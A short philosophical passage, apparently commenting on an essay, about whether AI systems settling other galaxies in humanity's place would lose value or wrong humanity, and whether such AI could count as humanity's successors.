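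If AI systems settled other galaxies instead of humans, the universe might contain less of value. Anyone who argues this on the grounds that there would be fewer good lives must also count the lives of AI systems. The total might not fall at all if AI systems filled those galaxies with good lives, but the loss would be immense if they filled them with machinery that felt nothing. It is harder to say that this would wrong humanity, whose claim to galaxies it has never visited is based on little more than having been nearby first.

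The size of humanity's share also depends on who counts as part of humanity. The essay includes minds that were never human in humanity's future if people would, on reflection, endorse including them. If the AI systems that settled the four billion galaxies met this condition, humanity would have lost none of those galaxies. So someone who cites humanity's tiny share as evidence that AI systems aren't its children is assuming the conclusion.
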